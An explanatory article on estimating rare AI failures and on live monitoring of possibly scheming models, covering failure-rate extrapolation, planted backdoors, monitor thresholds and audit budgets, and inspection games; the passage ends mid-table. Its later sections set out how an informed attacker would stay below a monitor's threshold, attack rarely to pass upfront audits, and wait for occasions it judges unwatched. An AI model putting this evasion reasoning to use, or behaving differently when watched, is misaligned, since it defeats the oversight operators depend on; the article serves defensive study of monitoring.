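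Another experiment tested behaviour closer to scheming. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. Under these instructions, the same model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers forecast the highest probability of this misaligned answer with an average error of 0.05. In the cases that matter most, where the misaligned answer was not the likelier one under any instructions in the test, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for a simpler curve. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

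All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that users don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on live traffic, which would reduce any mismatch between test and deployment queries.

### Making the failure common in an altered model

Developers often have, or can make, a less safe version of a model that fails frequently. Importance sampling uses replies from that version to estimate how often the original fails. Researchers weight each reply by its probability in the original divided by its probability in the less safe version. If a harmful reply is 10,000 times likelier in the less safe version, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With enough samples, the weighted average approaches the original's true failure rate, provided the less safe version can produce every harmful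 reply that the original can.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used altered models, made by adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal values as it ran, to estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Rates this low matter when a request is repeated many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the likeliest next word. With random sampling and 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the rate for a request by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to deployment.

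In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use models in between the original and the altered one. They pair Qwen 3 4B, another small open model, with a copy that lacks the internal direction associated with refusing. For each new word, they run both models and blend their logits, the raw scores that determine the probabilities. A setting *α* controls the blend, with 0 for the altered model and 1 for the original.

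The procedure begins at *α* = 0.95 and moves towards the altered model in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies to the same harmful prompt at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then works back towards the original with more replies per step, up to 100, and stops when none comply. Over this range, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as *α* rises, and Pernice and Aranguri extend the line to *α* = 1, the original model. If 10 percent of replies comply at 0.6 and 1 percent at 0.7, the estimated rate for the original is one in 100,000.

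The test was to identify which harmful prompts the original model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries, using only prompts it had refused 100 times out of 100. The method separated these prompts from the rest as well as direct sampling did with 20 times as many rollouts (complete replies). Limiting the initial search to ten replies per step raised the saving to 28 times, and the best setting reached 30. The method also beat importance sampling. However, the test measures only whether a method ranks the prompts correctly, so a method that made every rate ten times too high would get the same result.

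Pernice and Aranguri note that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight-line relationship is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. The need for a second model is a serious limit for scheming. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but it does not necessarily make the model act more often on a hidden aim. An operator would need a version of the model that pursues the aim openly, and an operator who had one would already know that the aim existed.

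Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, change the queries instead of the model. They keep the queries that produce the most extreme replies, generate variations that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If one query in ten passes at each of four stages, the final behaviour has a rate of 0.1^4, or one in 10,000, although no stage has to find anything rarer than one in ten. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often models produce extremely long replies. They warn that these rates apply to their artificial prompts, not to deployment. The method also needs intermediate cases, such as long replies that lead to very long ones, and an attack that needs a particular cue may have none.

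### Estimating a rate from the network's structure

These methods fail if nobody can find or produce an example of the harmful behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI alignment group, wants to estimate the rate of the behaviour without such an example. It illustrates the idea with a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

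ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) describes the first experiment, on language models with one, two and four layers. The researchers fed the models eight kinds of random text and picked next words that the models would output between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method could use about as much computing as 65,000 model runs, so direct sampling would almost always have estimated the probability as zero.

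Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the chosen word more likely. The other two used activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail. The better extrapolation method splits the final internal values into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 10,000 runs give 100 million combinations.

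Importance sampling performed best. The weaker form of activation extrapolation did barely better than guessing the same constant every time. The task was far simpler than forecasting an attack, because the behaviour was a single word and each word of the input was drawn independently.

ARC has since adopted a more precise aim, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator which, given a short explanation of a particular network's structure, predicts that network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined, but which roughly means that it never assumes unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. If a model behaves well on 100 test inputs, sampling would suggest that it nearly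 always does, whereas a mechanistic estimator would treat only those 100 as settled and draw no conclusion from them about the rest. This is the right way to treat a model that may be behaving well because it is being watched.

ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling in every case would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. It gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and analysis of the network has shown that they are independent, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Observing it directly would take about 10^18 samples, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

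Three million samples is the bare minimum. A million for each condition gives only a 25 percent chance of seeing each of the three at least once. Tripling the samples raises that to 86 percent, and the total is still far fewer than 10^18. Whether the conditions are independent matters much more. If a single cause makes all three true together, the catastrophe happens once in a million inputs, a trillion times more often than the estimate.

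A former ARC researcher makes this point in *Low Probability Estimation*, part of a series on obstacles to ARC's plans. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too, and that correlation depends on the people writing them, so studying the network alone will not reveal it. ARC holds that an estimate needs to reflect only the correlations that the model itself has learned.

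#### Where the programme stands in 2026

ARC's best published result, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), is for untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's algorithms beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using about as much computation as *N* samples, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30 percent.

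The algorithm does not yet work on trained networks because training creates patterns that it does not track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by an ARC researcher, describes a plan to fix this by watching training, recording structure as it forms and passing it to the estimator as advice. The researcher acknowledges that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

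The former ARC researcher doubts that the plan can succeed, calling good low-probability estimation "extremely hard, potentially impossible". In the post, the researcher asks how likely ChatGPT is to answer ten random dictionary words with at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. So many unlikely routes lead to that ending that the researcher sees no way to add up their probabilities. The post predates much of ARC's current work, but a method for untrained networks does not answer the question.

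In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), ARC concedes that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But ARC argues that detecting a deceptive model doesn't require accuracy. A catastrophic action is too complicated to take by accident, so a model that sometimes chooses one deliberately should take such actions far more often than a model that never does. A crude estimate might be enough to tell them apart.

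### Why a deliberate trigger breaks the forecast

Suppose two models each attack once in 20 million actions on average, or about 50 times in a billion. The first is equally likely to attack in every situation. The second attacks half the time when it sees a particular cue, which appears in one action in 10 million, and otherwise never attacks.

The first model is easier to catch. If testers know what an attack would look like, they can compute its probability from the model's outputs in a single situation, without waiting for it to happen. An altered model that attacks more often would also help. With the second model, a test of 1,000 situations has only a one in 10,000 chance of including the cue. Without the cue, the ten highest elicitation probabilities reflect the model's ordinary lapses, so a line through them would carry no information about the attacks, even if it fit perfectly.

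Blending in an altered model helps with the second model only if the altered version attacks without the cue. Of these approaches, only ARC's does not assume that common and rare behaviour share a cause, because it looks for the mechanism of the attack in the network. It is also the furthest from working on a real language model.

A scheming model might not use such a sharp cue. If it attacks when it thinks it is unlikely to be caught, its estimate of that risk could change gradually and sometimes be wrong. Testers might then see the probability of an attack rise as supervision appears to weaken, and extrapolation depends on a trend of this kind. ARC similarly argues that even a deceptive model that recognizes nearly every test will occasionally mistake one for real use. This is the best reason to expect forecasting to work against a schemer, but it is untested because none of these experiments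 varied how likely the model was to be caught.

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gives a worst-case example based on RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. A model could behave well until its input contains the correct factors, which it could check by multiplying them. Testers cannot put the factors in a test because they don't know them, and any random process for generating inputs would produce them with negligible probability. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible attack rate. ARC acknowledges that its current ideas would miss cases like this. It hopes eventually to use the model's own information about its future inputs, but the former ARC researcher knows of no proposal for doing so. To stay hidden this way, the model would have to pass up every opportunity to attack until somebody factored the number.

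### The limit set by planted backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find some triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes how a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor, a secret way of changing an input that makes the model give a different answer. The first construction works for any machine learning model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and behaves normally if there is none, so a tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries will distinguish the altered model from a clean one.

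Their second construction applies to certain learning algorithms that rely on random features, and it hides a backdoor even from someone who has the complete weights and training data. The trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the algorithm's random numbers.

The proof rules out a general method for certifying that a finished model has no trigger, at least when its trainer may be hostile. It does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers, or that a scheming model could build one into its own weights. A company that trains its own models controls the data and the random numbers used in training, while the outside inspector in the proof controls neither. ARC's plan to watch training depends on that control. *Mike's-Eye View* accepts that studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could deliberately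 scramble the model's weights well enough.

The proofs concern the search for a trigger before it is used. Once the trigger appears in deployment, the model has to take a harmful action, which a live monitor can score like any other.

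## What a fixed threshold catches with a limited audit budget

Lowering a live monitor's threshold sends the auditors more attacks, but also more honest actions than they may have time to examine.

### Moving the threshold

To measure this trade-off, an operator runs the monitor on a set of known attacks and a set of known honest actions. Suppose a threshold of 0.9 flags 40 percent of the attacks and one in 10,000 honest actions. A threshold of 0.7 flags 80 percent and one in 1,000, and a threshold of 0.4 flags 95 percent and one in 50. The share of attacks flagged is the monitor's recall, and the share of honest actions flagged is its false-positive rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

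The curve always starts at zero recall and zero false positives, where the threshold is too high for any action to reach, and ends at 100 percent for both, where the threshold is so low that the monitor flags every action. A monitor that assigned scores at random would trace a straight line between these ends. A useful monitor's curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because high thresholds catch the most blatant attacks, and each further reduction flags more honest actions per additional attack caught. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raises recall by 40 percentage points and the false-positive rate by less than 0.1 points. Lowering it further to 0.4 raises recall by only 15 more points and the false-positive rate by another 1.9 points.

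An audit budget limits which points on the curve an operator can choose. When attacks are rare, nearly every alert comes from an honest action, so the number of alerts is close to the false-positive rate times the number of actions. If auditors can examine 1,000 actions out of 10 million and want to examine every alert, the false-positive rate can't exceed one in 10,000. The threshold then has to be 0.9, and the probability of catching an attack is about 40 percent. To improve on that, the operator needs more auditors or a monitor that catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

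### Ten attacks in ten million actions

Suppose the operator keeps the threshold at 0.7 anyway, because 80 percent recall sounds much better than 40. The model takes 10 million actions, of which 10 are attacks. The monitor flags about 8 of the attacks and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 10,000 honest actions. Only about one alert in 1,250 is an attack. The auditors draw 1,000 alerts at random, about a tenth of the total, so the chance of catching a given attack is

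0.8 × 1,000/10,008 ≈ 0.08.

On average they find 0.8 of the 10 attacks, and they have about a 57 percent chance of finding at least one. That may be tolerable if catching one attack is enough to get the model taken out of use before it does serious damage, but it is poor protection if each attack does lasting harm.

Better recall hardly helps here, since even a monitor that flagged all 10 attacks would only raise the catch probability from 8 to 10 percent. Reducing false alarms helps far more. The table shows this by comparing monitors that all flag 80 percent of attacks but differ in how many honest actions they flag.

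| False-positive rate | Alerts | Alerts for each attack among them | Catch probability with 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 62,500 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 12,500 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,250 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1,008 | 126 | 79% |
| 0.001% | 108 | 14 | 80% |

Once the false-positive rate is down to about one in 10,000, the auditors can examine almost every alert, and recall becomes the limit.

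Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy means judging an alarm without considering how rare the event is. He imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. At ten records per event, that is 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the detector never misses an intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2 percent of alarms are real. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the rate has to fall to one in 100,000. Several detectors whose test results he reviewed had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher.

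Axelsson also doubted that people would keep investigating. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false, though he had no experiments on computer security. In the example above, more than 99.9 percent of alerts are false, and a person who audits ten a day would see one real attack in about 125 working days. Under those conditions, it is hard to believe the assumption that an audit always reveals an attack.

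The chance that an action below the threshold is honest also depends mostly on how rare attacks are. Here that chance is 99.99998 percent, since only 2 of nearly 10 million unflagged actions are attacks. If the monitor missed all 10 attacks, it would still be 99.9999 percent.

The operator could catch more attacks with the same 1,000 audits by examining the highest scores first. Auditing a random tenth of the alerts at a threshold of 0.7 cuts both recall and false positives to a tenth, which leaves recall at 8 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces false positives by the same amount but gives a recall of 40 percent. In general, random auditing gives a result on the straight line from the origin to the threshold's point on the ROC curve, and a sensible monitor's curve lies on or above that line. As long as future attacks score like those in the test set, the operator should raise the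 threshold until the auditors can examine every alert.

### What tests of AI monitors measure

To reflect a limited audit budget, researchers usually test AI monitors by setting the threshold so that a chosen share of honest runs scores above it, then counting the attacks that also score above it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) set this share at 5 percent in *Back to Basics*, measured on 620 honest runs. Each score, from 0 to 100, applied to a whole run rather than a single action.

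The attacks came from a collection of 1,037 runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did an ordinary system-administration task alongside a hidden harmful one, such as stealing credentials or weakening a firewall. The collection's creators had refined the attacks against three monitors to make them look less suspicious, and had removed the agent's reasoning from the records. The six monitors tested were cheap models, all much weaker than the attacker, as an operator's trusted monitor may well be.

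Ben-Levi and colleagues sorted 1,200 of the monitors' failures by cause. In 621 of them the monitor did not notice the harmful action, and in 34 it found only part of the attack. In another 273 it described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation for it. In the remaining 272 it recognised the attack but still gave it too low a score. The last two groups make up 45 percent of the failures, and in these the monitor had found the harmful behaviour but scored it below the threshold.

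They then used mostly conventional software to add notes to the records. The notes traced which earlier step had created a file, flagged security-sensitive commands and marked effects that the task did not authorise. With the notes, the monitors caught the attack in about a quarter of the 1,200 failures. Recall at the 5 percent false-positive rate rose for five of the six monitors. All six improved on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random honest run. This measure is less useful to an operator because it averages over the whole curve, most of which lies at false-positive rates that no audit budget could cover.

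Even a 5 percent false-positive rate is high for an operator worried about rare attacks. If each run contains 50 actions, 10 million actions make 200,000 runs, and a 5 percent rate flags 10,000 of them. That is as many alerts as in the example above, but auditors would have 50 actions to read for each one. Published figures on OpenAI's internal monitor suggest a far stricter threshold, with about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs, or at most one in 10,000. Recall at a 5 percent false-positive rate is weak evidence of recall at that threshold, because the false-positive rate is at least 500 times lower and the ROC curve is usually steepest in that range.

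A test on 620 honest runs could not measure recall at that setting. Even if all 620 scores fell below the threshold, the rule of three would only put the false-positive rate below about 0.5 percent. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 honest runs with no alert. A company that already records its agents' work can easily collect that many, provided it can be sure that the runs are honest.

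### An attacker who knows the threshold

So far, we have assumed that attack scores do not depend on the threshold. An operator who tunes the threshold on a set of recorded attacks makes the same assumption. It is reasonable for careless attackers, and perhaps for an overeager model that takes a forbidden shortcut, but it fails for an attacker that knows the threshold and wants to avoid being caught.

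Such an attacker has a simple best response. If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, *s*(*a*) its suspicion score and *τ* the threshold, it picks the action that

maximises *h*(*a*) subject to *s*(*a*) ≤ *τ*.

No matter how many auditors there are, they never catch this attack, because it never reaches their queue. Recall against this attacker would be zero even if recall measured on past attacks were 99 percent.

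Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, built a game around this response. In their running example, an intruder chooses how many passwords to guess per second, and the defender chooses how many attempts per second justify an inspection. If she sets the limit too high, the intruder has a good chance of getting in, and if she sets it too low, she spends her time on people who forgot their passwords. A rational intruder guesses at the fastest rate the limit allows. In their model, the measured ROC curve describes only the intruders who attack at the same intensity whatever the limit is.

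The usual method sets the threshold that minimizes the expected loss from false alarms and missed attacks. Lisý and colleagues add the loss from rational attackers, who respond to the threshold. This loss never falls as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold leaves room for stronger attacks. The best fixed threshold against a mix of rational attackers and attackers who ignore the detector is therefore no higher than the usual one, and may be much lower. In one of their examples, a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad, and there are two rational attackers for each one who ignores the detector. The usual method picks a threshold of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5 if no attacker responds to it and 2.5 once the rational attackers do. Flagging everything gives a loss of 1.

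An operator with few auditors can't flag everything, so a limited budget favors a higher threshold. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the catch probability on the test set from 8 percent to about 40 percent. An informed attacker has no chance of being caught at either threshold. If the most harm an attacker can do at a given score is 100 times the score, the harm from each of its attacks rises from 70 to 90, even though every figure the operator can measure improves.

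The lower threshold has its own weakness, because crossing it is dangerous only if an audit is likely to follow. At 0.7, the auditors check one alert in ten, so an attack with a harm of 100 succeeds nine times in ten. If the attacker values each attack at the harm done and loses *P* when caught, it expects 90 − 0.1*P* from this attack, compared with a certain 70 if it stays below the threshold. Even an attacker that knows exactly where the threshold is will therefore stay below it only if *P* is more than 200. A penalty of four times the gain, as in the small game at the start, is large enough, but a penalty equal to the gain is not.

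A fixed threshold still discourages an informed attacker from the most blatant attacks. How much it limits the damage depends on how closely suspicion scores track harm. If an action would do 95 units of harm but looks like routine maintenance and scores 0.3, any threshold above 0.3 will miss it. Operators can reduce this problem by making the monitor better at recognising harm, which helps against every kind of attacker. Lisý and colleagues propose randomising the threshold so that an attacker cannot rely on scoring just below a known line.

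Recall can also fall when attackers change their methods without knowing the threshold. Axelsson describes a large test of intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which detection rates dropped sharply on attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen before. Similarly, Ben-Levi and colleagues report that the best AI monitors caught a high proportion of attacks on earlier tests, but that newer tests with harder attacks showed those results to be far too optimistic. In both cases the testers supplied the new attacks, so neither result measures how an attacker responds when the operator changes the threshold.

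### Fixed rules in taxation and air monitoring

Economists have measured that response in people and organisations. In 1995 the Spanish tax authority set up a special unit for firms with operating revenue above €6 million. The unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority, and they are better qualified on average, but tax rates and reporting duties are the same above and below that threshold. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied the accounts of 285,570 firms that reported operating revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

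If firms ignored the line, the number of firms would fall smoothly as revenue rises. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez fitted a smooth curve to the distribution, leaving out the region around €6 million, and compared it with the actual counts there. More firms than the curve predicted reported revenue just below the line, and fewer reported revenue just above it. Averaged over all the firms affected, including those that did not respond, reported revenue fell by about €94,000, or 1.6 percent. Among firms that responded, it fell by €276,000 or €520,000, depending on the method, which is 4.6 or 8.7 percent of revenue. The method that gives the lower estimate implies that about two thirds of the firms expected just above the line stayed there.

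A firm could get under the line by selling less or by underreporting its revenue. If firms had only sold less, spending on both materials and wages should have jumped as a share of revenue at the line. The wage share did rise, but the materials share fell sharply, which suggests that at least some firms reported falsely. The response was also stronger in sectors that sell mainly to other businesses, where invoices give auditors more to check. Firms did not react this way to a separate revenue limit below which their corporate tax rate was five points lower, so they apparently cared more about avoiding scrutiny than about that tax break.

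A published schedule is another fixed rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many stations measure fine particles in the air only once every six days, and it has posted each year's dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days using a satellite that passed over every day. Across 1,193 stations from 2001 to 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's reading the month before was above the annual legal standard, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

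The gap is hard to explain innocently because neither weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle. Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one. He found none around stations that measured every day, or around more than 800 stations that mostly kept the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites where the station closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. So somebody had been holding pollution down on the days when the official readings were taken.

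Part of the response probably came from local governments, which face penalties when a county breaks the standard. On monitored days, they were about 10 percent more likely to issue an air-quality warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. These warnings can reduce pollution for a day, but Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

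The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used newer data and found that 35.7 percent of intermittent stations had worse air on average when they were off. That share is weak evidence by itself, because many stations would have slightly worse air on their off days by chance. At stations on a one-in-three-day schedule, the air was about 9 percent worse on off days, although Zou had found no significant gap at such stations. Even at stations that were supposed to run every day, the air was about 4 percent worse when they were off, which no published calendar can explain. The inspectors suggested that local agencies might switch stations off when they expect bad air, but said that their results did not show malicious behaviour at any specific site.

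The EPA agreed to restrict the schedule to the state, local and tribal agencies that run the stations and their laboratories. This hides the dates from factories but not from the local authorities whose behaviour Zou had questioned. The EPA also agreed to regular screening against other pollution measurements, which does not depend on who knows the schedule.

### From firms and counties to AI models

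These studies support the incentive argument fairly directly. The organisations had something to lose, knew the rule and could adjust their behaviour, and their records looked better than their actual conduct. Average responses were small, but responses were much larger where the stakes were high. An operator should expect the same from a model that meets those three conditions, but it is uncertain whether any model does.

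A firm can read the €6 million limit in the rules and its own revenue in its books, whereas a model would have to work out both the threshold and the score the monitor will give its action. If it can only guess at them, it would have to stay well below the threshold to be safe, and so would do less harm than it otherwise could. Firms can also learn from filing every year, while a deployed model may get no feedback on how close it came to the threshold. A model's motive is even less certain, since firms want to pay less tax but no deployed model is known to scheme.

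The economists' methods are also hard to apply to rare attacks. An operator could look for an excess of actions just below the threshold, as Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez did with revenue. But if about 2,000 honest actions normally fall in that band, chance alone will move the count by about 45 either way, and ten attacks would not stand out. Zou's approach is more promising because it relies on a measure of harm independent of the monitor, such as a record of stolen credentials that later turn up in use, but he needed 13 years of daily observations to measure a gap of 1.6 percent.

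The mixed response of Spanish firms may make a fixed threshold look more effective than it would be against an AI model. Two thirds of the firms just above the line stayed there, so the special unit could still watch many of the firms it was meant to. Those firms differed in their costs, owners and willingness to lie, whereas copies of one AI model have the same weights. If one copy kept its attacks below the threshold, the others probably would too in similar situations, and the probability of catching an attack could fall at once from its measured value to almost zero.

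## How rarely, and when, a rational attacker acts

An attacker that cannot count on staying below the threshold can still choose how often and when to attack. Attacking less often helps the attacker pass an audit before deployment, but under live monitoring it mostly delays the first catch. Waiting for the right occasion is more dangerous because it can lower the chance that each attack is caught or increase the harm each one does.

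### What a low attack rate changes

Suppose every attack has the same catch probability *d*, independently of the others, and the operator withdraws the model as soon as auditors catch one. The model succeeds exactly *k* times if its first *k* attacks escape and the next one doesn't, which has probability (1 − *d*)^*k* × *d*. Averaging over all values of *k*, the expected number of successful attacks before the first catch is

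(1 − *d*)/*d*.

The attack rate does not appear in this formula. In the earlier example with 10 million actions, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent gave a catch probability of 8 percent, so the model would succeed 11.5 times on average before it was first caught. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent raised the catch probability about tenfold, to close to 80 percent, which cuts the average number of successes 46-fold, to 0.25.

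The number of attacks that succeed before auditors catch the model can differ a lot from the average. If auditors have an 8 percent chance of catching each attack, they could catch the first one, but the model also has a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least 20 times before they catch it.

The attack rate determines how long this takes. With a catch probability of 8 percent, a model that attacks once in a thousand actions will run for 12,500 actions on average before auditors catch it. At one attack in a million, it will run for 12.5 million, but it succeeds 11.5 times on average in both cases. The slower model also gives the operator more time to improve the monitor before most of the harm is done. If the deployment ends after at most *n* attacks, the expected number of successes is

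(1 − *d*)/*d* × (1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*),

which is 6.5 for ten attacks at 8 percent and 0.92 for a single attack. Under live monitoring alone, a model that wanted as many successes as possible would gain nothing by attacking rarely.

With an upfront audit, the model has to attack rarely. A model that attacks once in a thousand actions would almost certainly fail an audit of 100,000 actions, but one that attacks once in 10 million would pass 99 percent of the time. A billion deployed actions would then give it about 100 chances to attack, enough to bring its expected number of successes back to almost 11.5. The audit therefore reduces expected successes by only about 1 percent, while raising the live catch probability from 8 to 80 percent reduces them by 98 percent.

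A 2026 study found that frontier models can take an action at a specified, very low rate, usually with visible reasoning. That ability would help a scheming model pass an upfront audit, but it does not make any single attack harder to catch in deployment.

Because the attack rate affects only the timing, the length of a clean record is weak evidence of how many attacks have succeeded. If each attack has an 8 percent chance of being caught, 35 in a row would all escape about 5 percent of the time, so a clean record is compatible with 35 successful attacks whether it covers a week or a year.

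If one success would be catastrophic, the risk depends only on 1 − *d*, the chance that the first attack escapes. That chance is 92 percent in the weaker system and 20 percent in the stronger one. The stronger system would limit a model stealing individual customer records to a quarter of a success on average, but a model that needs to succeed only once would still have a one-in-five chance.

The formula is also very sensitive to the assumption that *d* is the same for every attack. Suppose the model is equally likely to favour a kind of attack that auditors catch 80 percent of the time or a kind they catch 1 percent of the time. The average catch probability is 40.5 percent, for which the formula gives about 1.5 successes. But the model would average 0.25 successes with the first kind and 99 with the second, so the correct average is almost 50. Testing the monitor on an equal mix of the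 two kinds would produce the same misleading 40.5 percent. An operator learns more from the catch probability for the kind of attack the monitor catches least often than from the average over all kinds.

Rare attacks may also be harder to catch if, as Axelsson feared, people stop taking alarms seriously when nearly all of them are false. If auditors missed half of the attacks they examined, the catch probability in the example would fall from 8 to 4 percent, and the expected number of successes would rise from 11.5 to 24. Operators can check for this by adding known attacks to the queue and counting how many the auditors recognise.

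### Waiting for a safe occasion

So far the model has attacked without regard to its circumstances. It could instead wait for an occasion when an attack would look ordinary. Suppose that on 95 percent of occasions an attack would score above the threshold, and that auditors examine every alert. They would then catch 95 percent of attacks made at random moments. But if the model has 50 independent occasions and can judge each of them perfectly, the chance that none is safe is only

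0.95^50 ≈ 0.08.

The model therefore has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one occasion for an attack that no auditor will see.

Recall measured on typical attacks is a poor guide to protection against such a model. To keep the chance that at least one of 50 occasions is safe for an attacker down to 5 percent, the monitor would have to flag attacks on 99.9 percent of occasions. With 1,000 occasions, it would need to flag them on 99.995 percent. A company whose agents take millions of actions gives an attacker far more occasions, so some of them are almost certainly safe. The amount of harm depends on whether the model can recognise them.

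#### How well the model must predict its own score

A model that tries to pick out safe occasions to attack has the same base-rate problem as the auditors. Only 5 percent of occasions are safe, so even if it rarely mistakes unsafe occasions for safe ones, most of the occasions it picks can be unsafe. Suppose it recognises 80 percent of the safe occasions and wrongly judges 10 percent of the unsafe ones to be safe. Out of 1,000 occasions, it picks 40 of the 50 safe ones and 95 of the 950 unsafe ones, so about 70 percent of its attacks would score above the threshold.

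| How the model chooses occasions | Share of its attacks that are safe | Expected successes before the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 0.05 |
| Recognises 80% of safe occasions, misjudges 10% of unsafe ones | 30% | 0.4 |
| Recognises 80% of safe occasions, misjudges 1% of unsafe ones | 81% | 4.2 |
| Judges perfectly | 100% | No limit |

A model that predicts its own scores moderately well would have eight times as many successes as one that picks occasions at random, but auditors would still probably catch its first attack. To expect several successes, it would have to mistake no more than about one in a hundred unsafe occasions for safe ones. Nobody has published such an error rate for a deployed model, and a model that never learns its scores would have little opportunity to improve. If the monitor is a closely related model, though, the two may treat similar actions as suspicious,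 so operators who use such a monitor should not assume that the model predicts its scores poorly.

#### When occasions resemble one another

The 8 percent figure also assumes that the occasions are independent, but occasions within one task are usually similar. If the 50 occasions come from five tasks with ten occasions each, and an attack is safe on either all of a task's occasions or none of them, the chance that no occasion is safe is 0.95^5, or 77 percent. If all 50 occasions were safe or unsafe together, the chance would be 95 percent.

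Correlation does not change the average number of safe occasions, which is 2.5 in every case. A model that finds any safe occasion has an average of about 2.7 if occasions are independent and about 11 if there are five tasks. Correlation helps an operator when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because the model is less likely to have any safe occasion. It helps less when harm builds up over many attacks, because a model that finds one safe task can attack throughout it.

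### Inspections over several periods

The auditor can also choose when to act. Game theorists have studied the timing of inspections since the arms control negotiations of the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the research organisation RAND, Dresher considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces how the subject spread from arms control to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

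The smallest interesting version of the game has two periods and one inspection. The violator can break the agreement at most once, in either period, and sees whether the inspector has already used the inspection. An inspection always reveals a violation in the same period. The inspector gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the violator's payoffs are the negatives of these.

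If the inspector inspects in the first period and the violator waits, the second period is unprotected and the violation succeeds. If neither acts in the first period, the inspector still has the inspection for the second, so the violator complies. The payoffs to the inspector from the choices in the first period are therefore:

| | Violator waits | Violator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | +1 |
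| Inspector holds back | 0 | −1 |

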